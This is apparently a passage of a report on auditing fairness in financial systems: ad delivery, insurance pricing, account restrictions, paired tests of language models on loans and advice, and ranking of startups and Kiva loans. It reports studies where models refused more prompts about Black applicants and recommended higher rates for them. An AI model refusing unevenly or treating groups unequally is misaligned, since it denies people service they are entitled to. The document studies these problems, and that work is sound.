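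The published case uses simulated customers. McCalman explains that a full assessment reveals a bank's priorities, performance and customer profiles, which are confidential and useful to competitors. Banks in the team assessed similar systems internally to check that the simulation was realistic. Veritas therefore provides a worked method but no public evidence on how any bank's marketing treats different groups. Anyone can try the method with *veritastool*, a free package on PyPI whose tutorials include an uplift model that picks existing customers for a call about a loan.

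### Who sees a credit advertisement

Outsiders can test advertising more easily because they can buy ads. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) reports that Facebook, to settle several lawsuits, stopped advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age, gender or postcode. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) reports that later audits found Facebook still delivered housing and job ads differently by race and gender, even when the advertiser had chosen a balanced audience.

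The cause is the auction that decides which ad each user sees. Meta, Facebook's owner, multiplies an advertiser's bid by the estimated chance that the user will click or take some other desired action, then adds a score for the ad's quality. If a lender bids $10 per click and the system expects 2% of men and 1.5% of women to click, showing the ad is worth 20 cents for a man and 15 cents for a woman, ignoring quality. Men would then see the lender's ad and women would see a rival ad worth 18 cents for either group, even though the lender targeted both equally.

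Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta built a system that adjusts bids to keep a housing ad's audience close to the mix of people eligible to see it. The gap, called variance in the settlement, is half the sum of the absolute differences between each group's share of the views and its share of the eligible audience. If men are half of the eligible audience but receive 40% of the views, the variance is 10%. Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. A court was to oversee Meta's compliance on housing until 27 June 2026, according to the Justice Department.

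Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. In each pair, they labelled one ad as housing to switch the correction on. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget. The researchers drew audiences balanced by race and gender from North Carolina voter records, and inferred the race of the people reached from their location.

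Without the correction, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 tests. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender gaps were mostly small even without the correction. The researchers had to estimate the eligible mix from the average audience of the corrected ads, which makes it easier for those ads to pass.

The credit label worked much less well than the housing label. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as housing, about 43–44% of its views went to Black users. With a credit or employment label, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without any correction, and the variance stayed above 10%. This comparison depends less on the estimated baseline, but it rests on three repetitions of an ad unrelated to credit. The researchers did not test whether real loan ads show the same pattern.

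The correction also reduced the ads' reach by 9.8% on average and raised the average cost of reaching a thousand different people by 12%. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, fewer people in both of the compared groups saw it, so the gap shrank without either group gaining. Imana and colleagues found that an alternative that splits the advertiser's budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost, than Meta's system.

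An auditor should also check what a compliance target counts. The settlement counts views, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has no gender gap. It also counts ads equally, regardless of size. Meta must keep the variance by race below 10% for 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of 32,867 political ads that exempting the largest 19% would leave about 79% of all views uncorrected. They show that the target would allow this, but not that Meta does it.

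The wording of advertisements can also differ by audience. Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025), in *Towards Equitable AI*, had ChatGPT write 1,700 slogans for a savings product, 100 for each of 17 audiences. Slogans for women, younger people, low earners and people with less education differed most from the general ones. Some difference was to be expected because every prompt named its audience. The study does not show that anyone received a worse product or price.

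### Prices and willingness to pay

Chhun and colleagues point out that competition explains why insurers charge people different prices. Suppose half of an insurer's customers cost it $200 a year in claims and half cost $400. A single price of $300 covers its costs. But a rival that can identify the cheaper half can win them over by offering $250. The first insurer must then charge the rest $400. Each insurer therefore has a reason to sort customers by risk as finely as it can.

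Prices can also depend on willingness to pay rather than expected cost. Suppose every customer costs an insurer $400, and it charges $440 to those who seem likely to shop around and $520 to those who do not. If 20% of group A and 50% of group B pay the higher price, the average is $456 for A and $480 for B. B's average price is only 5% higher, but the insurer's average margin over cost is 43% higher, at $80 compared with $56. Checking whether predicted claims match actual claims would not reveal this difference, because the insurer may have estimated the risk correctly. The auditor has to compare prices among customers with the same expected cost, after checking that the cost estimates are accurate for both groups.

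Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2025) warn in *A scalable toolbox for exposing indirect discrimination in insurance rates* that machine-learning models used to set premiums can pick up spurious or unwanted correlations, and that fairness is hard to put into practice because it is ambiguous. Accuracy is not a complete defence, since the EU bans using sex to set premiums even though women statistically have fewer car accidents than men.

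The AI Act also treats risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk, but does not list car or home insurance. The EU's insurance authority, EIOPA, issued a broader but non-binding opinion in August 2025. It recommends that insurers look for proxies, remove or reduce bias where possible and monitor their AI systems with fairness measures.

### Risk ratings and restricted accounts

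Banks also rate customers for the risk of money laundering or fraud. A high rating can lead to repeated questions, delayed payments, or a frozen or closed account. A wrongful restriction can stop someone from receiving wages or paying rent, so the main concern is how often it happens to innocent customers in each group.

Suppose a bank has 50,000 customers in group A and 10,000 in group B. It restricts 500 accounts in A and 300 in B, and its reviews find wrongdoing in 50 and 30 of them, respectively. The bank's alerts are equally reliable for both groups, since 10% prove correct in each, but it has wrongly restricted about 0.9% of innocent customers in A and 2.7% in B. The four-fifths rule would miss this disparity because 99% of A and 97% of B keep full access, and the rule can miss such differences when approval rates are very high.

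If the bank argues that wrongdoing is more common in B, its own records are weak evidence, because it finds wrongdoing mostly where it looks, and the model flags customers in B more often. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged customers would help, but if one in a thousand is guilty, a sample of a thousand would find only about one case. However, the rate of wrongful restriction hardly depends on how many unflagged customers are guilty, since almost all of them are innocent either way.

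The auditor should also compare how long customers wait to regain access and how often a review overturns the first decision. Successful appeals undercount the mistakes, because some customers give up or move to another bank. French law softens the effect, because the Banque de France can require a bank to open an account for a person who has none. But this does not compensate a customer for the weeks without access to money.

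Customers can rarely run such a test themselves. Chhun and colleagues observe that people may struggle to prove algorithmic discrimination because they cannot see the data or the model, or do not know that an algorithm was involved. Evidence about risk ratings and account restrictions therefore has to come mainly from the bank or from a supervisor that can demand its records.

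## Auditing language models that assess borrowers and advise clients

Outsiders can rarely see how a bank sorts its customers, but anyone who can query a language model can test it. The main method is the paired test, in which a tester submits two cases that differ only in a group signal, such as the applicant's name, and compares the answers. If the model starts each conversation without a record of earlier ones, the tester can repeat the comparison as often as the budget allows, whereas a loan officer would notice the same application under another name.

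### How a paired test works

To test an assistant that reads loan files and recommends approval or refusal, a bank might start with, for example, 500 realistic files, preferably adapted from past applications. The set includes many borderline cases, because changing an applicant's name can rarely affect the recommendation if the model approves nearly everyone. Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024) had this problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* with Meta's Llama 3 models, which approved at least 99% of mortgage applications.

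The tester makes two copies of each file that differ in one signal, such as a name typical of Black Americans on one copy and a name typical of White Americans on the other. Each group needs several names, because a single name can have associations of its own. In the medical audit *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the one apparent pattern came from a single name.

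The tester then gives each copy to the model several times, each time in a new conversation, and varies the order of the answer options. Repeats matter even when the tester sets the model's "temperature", which controls randomness, to zero, because providers do not guarantee identical answers.

Suppose the model approves 30 files only under the White name and 18 only under the Black name, and gives the same answer for the other 452. The gap in approval rates is (30 − 18)/500, or 2.4 percentage points. McNemar's test, the standard check for paired decisions, squares the difference between the two counts and divides by their sum. This gives 144/48 = 3.0, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so chance could explain the gap.

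The tester also submits identical pairs to measure the noise floor, the rate at which answers differ when nothing has changed. If 40 of 500 identical pairs get different answers, most of the 48 differences were probably not caused by the names. A test of this size would reliably detect only gaps of about 4 points or more.

Approvals are a coarse measure, so the tester should also compare interest rates or loan amounts, as well as how often the model fails to answer. Bowen and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model, answered nearly every prompt about a White applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant. Discarding the unanswered prompts would hide this difference.

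Finally, the tester changes a fact that should matter, such as income, to check that the model responds to it. Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, ran this test on systems that decide how to resolve customers' complaints. The systems responded 49 to 387 times more strongly to relevant facts than to the customer's writing style.

### Where the results can mislead

Names are realistic but ambiguous signals of race. A name can also suggest social class, and *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) notes that people rate some names as more foreign than others. Stating the applicant's race removes the ambiguity, but a real loan file given to a model would rarely include race. An applicant's university is also an ambiguous signal. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) compared applicants from Howard University, a historically Black institution, with applicants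 from Brigham Young University, where nearly all students belong to the Mormon church. Any difference between the two groups could reflect religion as well as race.

An unrealistic prompt can reverse an audit's result. When Cook and Kazinnik gave the model Command R only a credit score and the applicant's race, it offered Black applicants interest rates averaging 97 basis points (0.97 percentage points) lower than White applicants' rates. With a fuller application, its rates for Black applicants were 23 basis points higher than for White applicants. A bank should therefore test the prompt, documents and settings it actually uses, and test again when any of them changes.

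Results also depend on the model's version. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) ran the same test on many models, giving each one 24,024 pairs of résumés under Black and White names. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, had a gap of 2.1 percentage points. GLM-5.1, from April 2026, had a gap of 1.6 points in the opposite direction. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, had a gap of only 0.14 points, which was not significant. It still gave different answers for 1,775 pairs, but 871 differed in one direction and 904 in the other, so they almost cancelled out. Some of these differences may be noise, so a tester needs the comparison with identical copies.

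A legitimate difference in circumstances can look like bias if the loan file omits it. Bowen and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo recommended interest rates 17 basis points higher for 70-year-olds than for 30-year-olds with the same finances. The loans ran for 30 years, and the files gave applicants' current income but not their expected retirement income. Adding expected pension income to both files would show whether the model was responding to age itself or to uncertainty about future income. US law would still forbid a lender to count an elderly applicant's age against them.

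A paired test also misses harm from inputs that both copies share. If a model marks down everyone from a certain postcode, it marks down both copies equally and passes. Auditors therefore still need to compare approval rates among real applicants, as they would for a conventional credit model.

### Adjusting the inside of open models

In July 2024, Cook and Kazinnik tested five open models, whose parameters anyone can download: Mistral v0.3, two sizes of Llama 3.1, Command R and Command R+. The researchers simulated 197 mortgage applicants based on the statistical profile of real ones and stated each applicant's race as Black or White.

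With full applications, all five models recommended rates that averaged 5 to 32 basis points higher for Black applicants. Between 17% and 42% of applicants got a different rate when the race label changed. In four models, the gap exceeded the 6.5 basis points that an earlier study found in real mortgage lending after similar controls. The gaps fell to between 1 and 16 basis points when a university replaced the race label.

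They then tried to reduce the gaps by changing how the models process an application. A language model passes text through layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers. The researchers fed in pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white" and found the main direction in which these numbers differed. While a model processed an application, they added or subtracted a small multiple of that direction at each layer. They tried a range of multiples and kept the one that left the smallest gap.

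| Model, with race stated | Average rate difference, before and after (basis points) | Applicants with different rates, before and after (of 197) |
|---|---|---|
| Command R | 23.5 → 12.8 | 64 → 53 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 → 12.0 | 75 → 55 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 6.5 → 6.1 | 24 → 23 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 32.4 → 9.5 | 31 → 10 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 14.0 → 3.9 | 52 → 19 |

Across all their trials, the adjustment reduced the average difference by about a third. It never removed every differing case, and in one trial with a short prompt it made them more common. The researchers chose the best multiple using the same applicants they used to measure the improvement, so it might work less well on new ones.

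The method also has a legal problem, because altering the processing of only one group's applications would generally be disparate treatment. For four of the five models in the table, the best result came from changing White applicants' rates, which narrows the gap without making the loan cheaper for any Black applicant.

### Mortgage recommendations and instructions in the prompt

Bowen and colleagues made 6,000 prompts from 1,000 real US mortgage applications from 2022, giving each application three different credit scores and labelling the applicant as Black or White. In April 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than White applicants and recommended interest rates 35 basis points higher for them. For applicants with a credit score of about 654, the gaps were 13.3 percentage points and 47 basis points.

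For GPT-4 Turbo, the effect on approvals was as large as that of a 120-point drop in a White applicant's credit score. This comparison makes the effect look larger than it was, because the model's approvals depended only weakly on the score. The average equivalent across models was about 52 points.

All eight models in the study recommended higher interest rates for Black applicants, by 7 to 47 basis points. A rerun of GPT-4 Turbo in July 2024 found a larger approval gap of 13.5 percentage points. The gaps were much smaller when only the applicant's name indicated race. Applicants with distinctively Black names were approved 1.3 percentage points less often and received interest rates 10 basis points higher. Changing the applicant's city from the one with the state's smallest Black population share to the one with the largest raised interest rates by 6 basis points and had no clear effect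 on approvals.

The researchers next told GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias." The approval gap disappeared, and the rate gap fell from 35 to 14 basis points. A second instruction, to comply with fair-lending law, closed about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the rate gap, but largely by treating White applicants worse. Their approval rate fell by 4.2 percentage points, while Black applicants' rose by 1.9. Recommended rates went up for both groups, by 18 basis points for White applicants and about 7 for Black applicants. The researchers stated race openly in testing both instructions, so the results do not show how well the instructions work when a model infers race from a name.

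Cook and Kazinnik object that an instruction may hide a bias without removing it. The decision matters more to a refused applicant than the mechanism behind it, but a bias that is only hidden may return when someone rewrites the prompt, so the bank would have to repeat the paired test after every change.

Bowen and colleagues also examined 1,000 approved loans with known repayment records to judge whether risk could justify the gap. When GPT-4 Turbo was not given borrowers' race, the interest rates it recommended showed no significant racial gap after controls for credit risk. When it was given their race, the gap was 43 basis points. Black and White borrowers paid late about equally often, and the researchers concluded that the higher interest rates were unlikely to maximise profit. The repayment evidence is weak, however, because the estimated difference in late payment was 1 percentage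 point with a 95% interval from about −7 to +9, so the sample could not show that the groups were equally risky.

### Equal decisions and hidden associations

Tripathy and Buckmann (May 2026) found no gap in the models' outputs across 1,500 pairs of applications that differed only in the name. Gemma-3-12B, an open Google model, approved 27.27% of applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The two applications got different decisions in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. The model also leaned towards approval or refusal equally strongly for both groups. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B treated the groups alike too.

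If the pairs are independent, the true gap for Gemma probably lies between −0.5 and +0.7 points. This range excludes the 1.3-point gap that Bowen and colleagues found with names, but the result does not show that language models became fairer between 2024 and 2026. The two studies used different models and prompts, and Gemma refused most applicants whereas GPT-4 Turbo approved most.

Tripathy and Buckmann then examined the numbers the models compute internally. In Gemma, the average difference between those for Black and White names grew from layer to layer until the last, where it nearly disappeared. To test whether this difference could affect decisions, they amplified it and added it to the middle layers while the model processed 32 approved applications with White names. Adding it at 40 times its natural size turned almost all the approvals into refusals. Adding or subtracting it rarely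 turned refusals into approvals. In Qwen, the intervention changed decisions most for applications with Black names, and in Llama it mainly made the answers incoherent.

The researchers repeated the exercise with pairs of names from the same racial group. The differences inside the model were much smaller and changed far fewer decisions, which suggests that the original signal was about race and not just unfamiliar words. This check is not decisive, because a smaller signal would have less effect regardless of its content. The experiment also amplified the racial association 40 times, which an ordinary loan file would not do.

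The equal decisions are still good evidence of how these models behave with this prompt, but the hidden associations mean that the models may behave differently if a bank changes the instructions or trains them further. Tripathy and Buckmann recommend testing a model's internal processing as well as its answers. Testing the internal processing requires access to the model's parameters, so a bank that rents a closed model would depend on the supplier.

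### Evidence on newer models

The models in these loan studies date from 2023 to 2025, so the gaps do not describe how the leading models of late 2026 treat borrowers. Some later audits of other decisions have found small differences between groups, or none. *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, from September 2026, found no demographic differences large enough for its tests to detect, but the models' verdicts changed with the wording of the prompt and the position of items in it. The paper warns against treating this result as proof that the models are fair.

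Priest's audit (November 2026) covers GPT-5-mini, the older GPT-4o-mini and Jev, a system that returns probabilities instead of text. It uses complaints that US financial firms' customers sent to the CFPB. Two language models, instructed to keep every fact, rewrote each complaint in 36 styles meant to suggest different ages, places, levels of education and social status. The three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a payment.

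In the final test on 1,000 held-back complaints, those written in the styles of older, college-educated and higher-status people received slightly more generous remedies. No gap in the share receiving money exceeded half a percentage point. However, two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about money 2.6% to 6.3% of the time. Some rewrites had changed a relevant fact, but decisions still differed among the rewrites that passed a separate check. A customer's chance of a payment can therefore depend on how they phrase the complaint.

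Priest also tried rewriting every complaint into one plain style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's gaps between education levels by 94% and between social status levels by 87%, and the model remained about as sensitive to the facts. But the rewriting reversed two of Jev's gaps and did not make individual decisions more stable. A bank that adopts this method should test it on its own system and check individual decisions as well as averages.

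### Advice by gender, caste and religion

Advice is harder to compare than a loan decision because two different answers can both be reasonable. Mahajan (2026), in *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, collected 31,734 answers that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o gave to invented clients. The clients all made the same request but differed in gender, caste, education, employment, age or district. GPT-4o advised each client and estimated their wealth, income and savings before and after they followed the advice.

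The model attributed more wealth to men than to women with otherwise identical profiles. In the paper's abstract, men's total resources are 60% higher than women's before the advice and 47% higher afterwards, but the averages in the main table give gaps of about 48% and 38%. According to the abstract, naming the client's district reduces the gap after the advice to 7.9%, but the table gives about 47%. Men have more in both sets of figures, but the size of the gap is uncertain, and so is the claim that location explains most of it.

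By the table's averages, clients from the Other Backward Classes, an official category of disadvantaged castes, ended up with about 25% less than clients in the General category, and clients from Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes with about 38% less. GPT-4o also steered women more often towards cautious saving, community support and basic financial literacy, and men more often towards investing and starting businesses.

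These estimates partly mirror real inequality. Mahajan found that they rose and fell with economic output per person across Indian states, with correlations of about 0.8 or higher. But even when an estimate matches the real average, a woman who earns more than that may get advice suited to someone much poorer.

In the July 2026 working paper *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues studied how advisers' and clients' religions affect the wording of advice. They collected 432 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about buying shares, a house or life insurance. The prompts varied whether the adviser and the client were each Christian, Muslim, Hindu or non-religious. The researchers classed only 12% to 18% of the answers as unbiased. When adviser and client shared a religion, the answer almost always referred to it, and non-religious clients often received appeals based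 on the adviser's faith.

The study did not test whether the recommendations themselves differed or whether clients were worse off. Because the prompts supplied the religious identities, the high rates also provide little evidence about ordinary conversations in which nobody mentions religion.

### When personalisation becomes unequal advice

Good advice depends on the client's circumstances, so giving everyone identical answers is not a sensible goal. If a Muslim client asks to avoid interest, the model should suggest suitable investments. But if the model infers that restriction from a client's name, it may not offer an ordinary savings account to someone who wanted one. Appealing to the adviser's faith is harder to defend when the client is not religious, because the appeal has no basis in the client's circumstances.

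A tester can separate these cases by running the paired test twice. The first version gives only the client's identity and request, as in the Indian study. The second adds the facts an adviser would need, such as income, savings, goals and tolerance for losses, and keeps them the same for both clients. If the advice no longer differs, the model was filling gaps with assumptions about the client's group, and the bank can set it up to collect those facts before it advises. If the advice still differs, the client's identity is changing it, and the bank needs to justify the difference.

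*What's in a Name?* (2024), an audit of advice from language models, considers a model that gives more conservative investment advice to racial minorities. Because race and wealth are correlated, some clients might be better off with this advice than with the advice everyone else gets. But the paper argues that any such difference should result from a deliberate decision that weighs the benefits against stigma and paternalism.

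The tester should also convert differences in advice into money, since advice that sounds cautious can cost a client a lot. Suppose two 35-year-olds with the same finances and tolerance for losses can each save $300 a month until they are 65. The model recommends a savings product to the woman and a diversified share fund to the man. If these return 3% and 6% a year, she will have about $175,000 and he will have about $301,000. The share fund could do worse than expected, but she was as willing as he was to take that risk.

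## Auditing the ranking of startups, loans and securities

Many systems that serve investors rank pitches, borrowers or shares instead of accepting or rejecting each one. Even so, investors may never look at those near the bottom of the list.

### Why a ranked list needs its own measure

Suppose a fund scores six startups. The three from group A score 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and the three from group B score 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. An auditor could calculate the adverse impact ratio (AIR) by counting the startups at the top of the list as approvals. If the partners meet the top three, the AIR is zero, and if they meet all six, it is 1.00. Neither figure suits a ranked list, because people read from the top and stop at different points.

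Exposure, the attention an item can expect from its position, suits it better. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use the same six scores for job seekers and give each position a weight. A standard choice is

weight = 1/log₂(1 + rank)

First place then has a weight of 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.50, and the next three places have weights of 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. Ranking the startups by score gives A's startups a total exposure of 2.13 and B's 1.17. B's average score is 96% of A's, but its exposure is 55% of A's. When groups differ in size, the auditor should compare the average exposure per startup.

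Alternating the groups raises B's exposure to 75% of A's if A goes first, and to 133% if B does. Singh and Joachims therefore let the system choose at random between several orders, with set probabilities. If 43% of readers saw the list that starts with B and the rest saw the other, B's exposure would average 96% of A's, in line with the scores. If a list's value is the sum of each score times its position weight, the mixture's average value is 0.4% lower than the value of the list in score order.

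Two equally good startups cannot get the same exposure from a single list, because only one can be first, but their exposure can even out over many lists. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) calls this amortized fairness. It works less well for a fund that reads each pitch once, because a startup that ranks low on one list may run out of money before it can rank high on another.

The result depends on the assumed position weights. If attention were proportional to 1/rank, B's exposure in the score-ordered list would be 34% of A's instead of 55%. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) notes that operators can measure attention with eye-tracking or estimate it by swapping items. A fund could instead log which pitches its partners open.

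### Whether exposure should follow merit

One standard is equal exposure for every group, which resembles independence. Another is exposure in proportion to merit, so that a group whose average merit is 96% of another's gets 96% as much exposure. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* also describes a version that counts clicks instead of exposure. A fund could count meetings with founders in place of clicks. Researchers call the exposure version "disparate treatment" and the click version "disparate impact", but neither is the legal test of that name.

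Proportional exposure prevents a tiny difference in scores from causing a large difference in attention. But it assumes that measured merit reflects true merit and does not correct errors in the measurement, as *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) points out. This is a serious problem for startups, because the measure often records what earlier investors chose to do.

Cassion, Qian and colleagues trained models on data from 48,676 companies to predict whether a startup will reach a priced funding round (*Investors Embrace Gender Diversity, Not Female CEOs*, 2021). The CEO's gender was the most important founder characteristic, ahead of a degree from a top university and the number of companies the founder had previously sold or listed on a stock market. This shows that a model trained to predict past funding can learn to rank women lower. It does not prove that investors discriminated, since companies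 led by women may differ in ways the data omit.

The choice of outcome used to measure merit can reverse an audit's conclusion. Zhang (2020), in *Discrimination in the Venture Capital Industry*, cites research on ventures from 1995 to 2001 in which those led by women were 63% less likely to obtain outside funding but equally likely to achieve an exit. If the audit measures merit by past funding, a ranking could give women's startups 37% of the exposure of men's and still count as fair, whereas measuring merit by exits would require equal exposure. Exits are the better measure here, but they also depend partly on funding, since a startup that nobody backs may not survive long enough to have one.

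### Identical pitches under different names

For *Bias In, Symbolic Compliance Out?* (2026), Botelho and colleagues gave GPT startup pitches that were identical except for the founder's name, which suggested the founder's gender and race. Across 26,000 evaluations, GPT did not systematically give founders from underrepresented minorities lower scores. It ranked them last less often, but they were no more likely to win.

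Moving up from last place helps a startup little if most attention goes to the top of the ranking. With the weights used above, a startup that moves from sixth to fifth gains 9% more exposure, while one that moves from second to first gains 58%. An auditor who compared only average ranks might conclude that GPT favoured minority founders, even though their chance of winning had not changed.

The researchers call this pattern symbolic compliance, meaning that GPT suppresses overt discrimination without changing how it judges a business. The rankings alone are weak evidence for that interpretation. The pitches were identical, so an unbiased judge should also give every founder the same chance of winning. The rankings differ from what an unbiased judge would produce at the bottom of the list.

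Further experiments support the researchers' interpretation better. GPT evaluated pitches alongside a simulated opinion from a biased human. It corrected the bias more readily when the opinion referred openly to the founder's identity than when it was phrased as neutral business criticism, but even then the corrections were limited. A fund that feeds partners' notes into its screening tool should include such notes in the test, because a remark that a founder "may struggle to lead engineers" could carry a prejudice that the model doesn't correct.

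The form of the question also matters. Rozado (2026) found a disparity when language models compared job candidates, but no apparent disparity when they rated résumés one at a time. *When the Top Answer Decides* (Havinga, 2026) shows how a small preference can grow when only the top answer counts. It asked models to guess the gender of a child from a phrase that gave no clue. One model gave "girl" an average probability of 0.59, but chose "girl" in 89% of the cases where its top answer was a girl or a boy. Neither study concerns investment, but a fund that picks one winner from each batch of pitches can amplify a small preference in the same way.

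A test that changes only names also misses any preference for a writing style. CUHK Business School's *Does AI perpetuate the boy’s club in startups?* describes a study in which ChatGPT showed no bias against feminine traits when it rated business ideas. But when researchers asked it to calculate an investment score, it favoured assertive, risk-embracing pitches, which they regard as masculine in style. Women can write such pitches too, so the fund should check whether the preference affects its own applicants unequally and whether the style predicts success.

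### How human investors treat the same founders

An auditor who finds a gap in a screening tool may want to know whether partners would do better, but experiments on human investors appear to conflict. For *Gender, Race, and Entrepreneurship*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2025) sent 80,000 emails about promising but fictitious startups to 28,000 venture capitalists and angel investors, who invest their own money. Emails from women received 9% more interested replies than identical ones from men, and emails from Asian founders received 6% more than those from White founders. These differences are small in absolute terms because replies were rare. At the 6.5% response rate Zhang cites for this experiment, a 9% advantage is about half a percentage point.

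Zhang ran two experiments. In one, investors rated invented startup profiles, knowing that honest ratings would help an algorithm match them with real startups. Overall, they treated founders from different groups alike. But as they tired, their ratings of women's startups fell, and by the end they were about 17% less likely to want contact with a startup led by a woman than with a similar one led by a man. The bias against women and Asian founders was concentrated among the most attractive startups. In the other experiment, Zhang emailed pitches to more than 17,000 investors, who were slightly more likely to open messages from women and Asian founders.

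Zhang proposes that investors favour these founders among weak startups and disfavour them among strong ones. Strong startups seldom raise money through unsolicited emails, so email experiments mostly measure how investors treat weak ones. Gornall and Strebulaev's emails described their startups as promising, so this explanation would reconcile the results only if investors doubted those startups because the emails were unsolicited. Zhang's racial comparison also covers mainly founders of East Asian origin, so it does not settle how investors treat Black founders.

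An audit of a screening tool should include excellent pitches as well as average ones, and report each group's chance of being ranked at the top separately from its chance of being ranked at the bottom. A fund has reason to run this test itself, because the law gives founders seeking equity little protection.

### Hiding who the founder is

A language model may recognise a founder from the rest of a profile even after the name is removed. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) built *VCBench*, a test set of 9,000 anonymised founders, most of them in the United States, of whom 810 had succeeded. They removed names, employers, locations and dates, replaced each university with its international ranking, and gave only the rough length of each job. They then asked models to work out who 300 of the successful founders were.

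| Model | Identified before anonymisation | Identified afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro, with web search | 77.0% | 15.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, without web access | 17.2% | 1.3% |

A model can look better at picking founders than it is if it recognises them. When Chen, Ternasky and colleagues hid only the founder's name, 45.8% of the founders that GPT-4o predicted would succeed had done so. With full anonymisation, the share fell to 29.1%. Some of the drop may come from the loss of useful detail, but they suspect that recognition explains more of it. A model that remembers famous founders would also favour people the press has already covered.

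Anonymisation does less to address unequal opportunity. The profiles still include university rank, industry, past jobs and earlier exits, and a founder whom investors ignored in 2012 is unlikely to have an exit on her record in 2018. VCBench reports no results by gender or race, so it does not show whether hiding identities narrows any gap. VCBench also acknowledges that founders from underrepresented groups are more likely to be missing from the data.

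VCBench's definition of success carries past investors' choices into the test. A founder counts as successful if the company raised more than $500 million, even without an exit. Every company that counts as a failure had raised at least $100,000 at the start, so the data cannot show how founders rejected by every investor would have done. This is the selective-labels problem again, and anonymising the profiles does not solve it.

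A fund can test the effect of anonymisation by ranking the same startups with and without identifying details and comparing each group's exposure. It needs separate group labels for this comparison. If the gap in exposure between groups disappears when the details are removed, names or recognition caused it. If the gap remains, the fund should examine the other inputs and the target variable.

### Re-ranking loans at Kiva

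Kiva is a nonprofit platform where members of the public lend small sums, usually $25, to borrowers around the world. Its mission includes equal access to capital across regions, but a system that recommends the loans each lender is most likely to support may keep showing borrowers from the same few places.

Liu and Burke (2018), in *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking*, tested a remedy that reorders the original model's output without changing the model. The method builds a new list one loan at a time. At each step, it adds a bonus to the predicted interest in any loan from a region not yet on the list, then picks the loan with the highest total.

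Suppose the bonus is 0.10 and a lender's predicted interest is 0.60 and 0.58 for two Asian loans, 0.50 for an African loan and 0.47 for a South American one. The first Asian loan still ranks first. The second Asian loan then gets no bonus because Asia is already on the list, so the African loan overtakes it with a score of 0.60. The second Asian loan ranks third, since the South American loan scores only 0.57 with its bonus. A larger bonus would bring in more regions but move the list further from the lender's preferences. One version of the method also gives larger bonuses to lenders who have already spread their loans across regions.

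Liu and Burke applied the method to eight months of Kiva's lending records. Re-ranking raised the average list's coverage of Kiva's eight regions from 34% to about 70%, with a 5% loss in ranking quality. They measured quality by how high the list placed loans of the kinds the lender had supported. The version that accounted for each lender's habits achieved almost the same coverage.

The gain looks large relative to the loss, but coverage is a crude measure of fairness. A region counts as covered whether its loan comes first or last, so an auditor should also calculate exposure. Treating regions equally can also strongly favor borrowers from regions with few loans. If a region with 1% of all loans gets one place in 70% of ten-loan lists, it receives 7% of the places, and each of its borrowers appears seven times as often as the average borrower. Kiva may want this, but it should choose it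 deliberately. The study also used past transactions, so it does not show whether lenders would have funded the loans that moved up.

Later fieldwork suggests that regional balance is only one of the platform's concerns. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues, 2026) describes three workshops that Burke and other researchers held with nine Kiva employees between December 2024 and June 2025. The researchers conclude that defining fairness by the distribution of outcomes is too narrow, because it leaves out whether the process is consistent and whether the platform treats and represents people appropriately, for example in how it tells borrowers' stories. Employees emphasised different concerns depending on whether they worked most closely with borrowers, lenders or local partner organisations.

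Robledo Yamamoto and colleagues used these workshop discussions to choose measures that Kiva's staff can monitor and debate. This approach suits a platform whose users want different things, but the workshops relied on employees to speak for borrowers. A platform should also ask borrowers which differences matter to them before it settles on a measure.

### Harm to people seeking capital and harm to investors

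A ranking can treat founders unfairly with so little effect on returns that a fund monitoring only returns would hardly notice. In the six-startup example, ordering by score gives B's startups 55% of the exposure that A's receive, but alternating the groups with A first would reduce the list's value by less than 0.2%. Conversely, a chatbot that tells everyone to buy the same share may expose savers to heavy losses without discriminating against anyone.

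| Ranked list | Test for people seeking capital | Test for the investor |
|---|---|---|
| Startups | Exposure and meetings by founder group, relative to merit | Later results of startups ranked high and low |
| Loans on a platform | Exposure and funding by borrower group or region | Repayment, and fit with what the lender wants to support |
| Listed securities | Effect on a company's cost of capital, usually indirect | Forecast errors, fees and concentration against a benchmark |

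Someone who buys an existing share pays its previous owner. The company benefits only indirectly, for example if a higher share price lets it raise new money more cheaply.

### Concentrated recommendations

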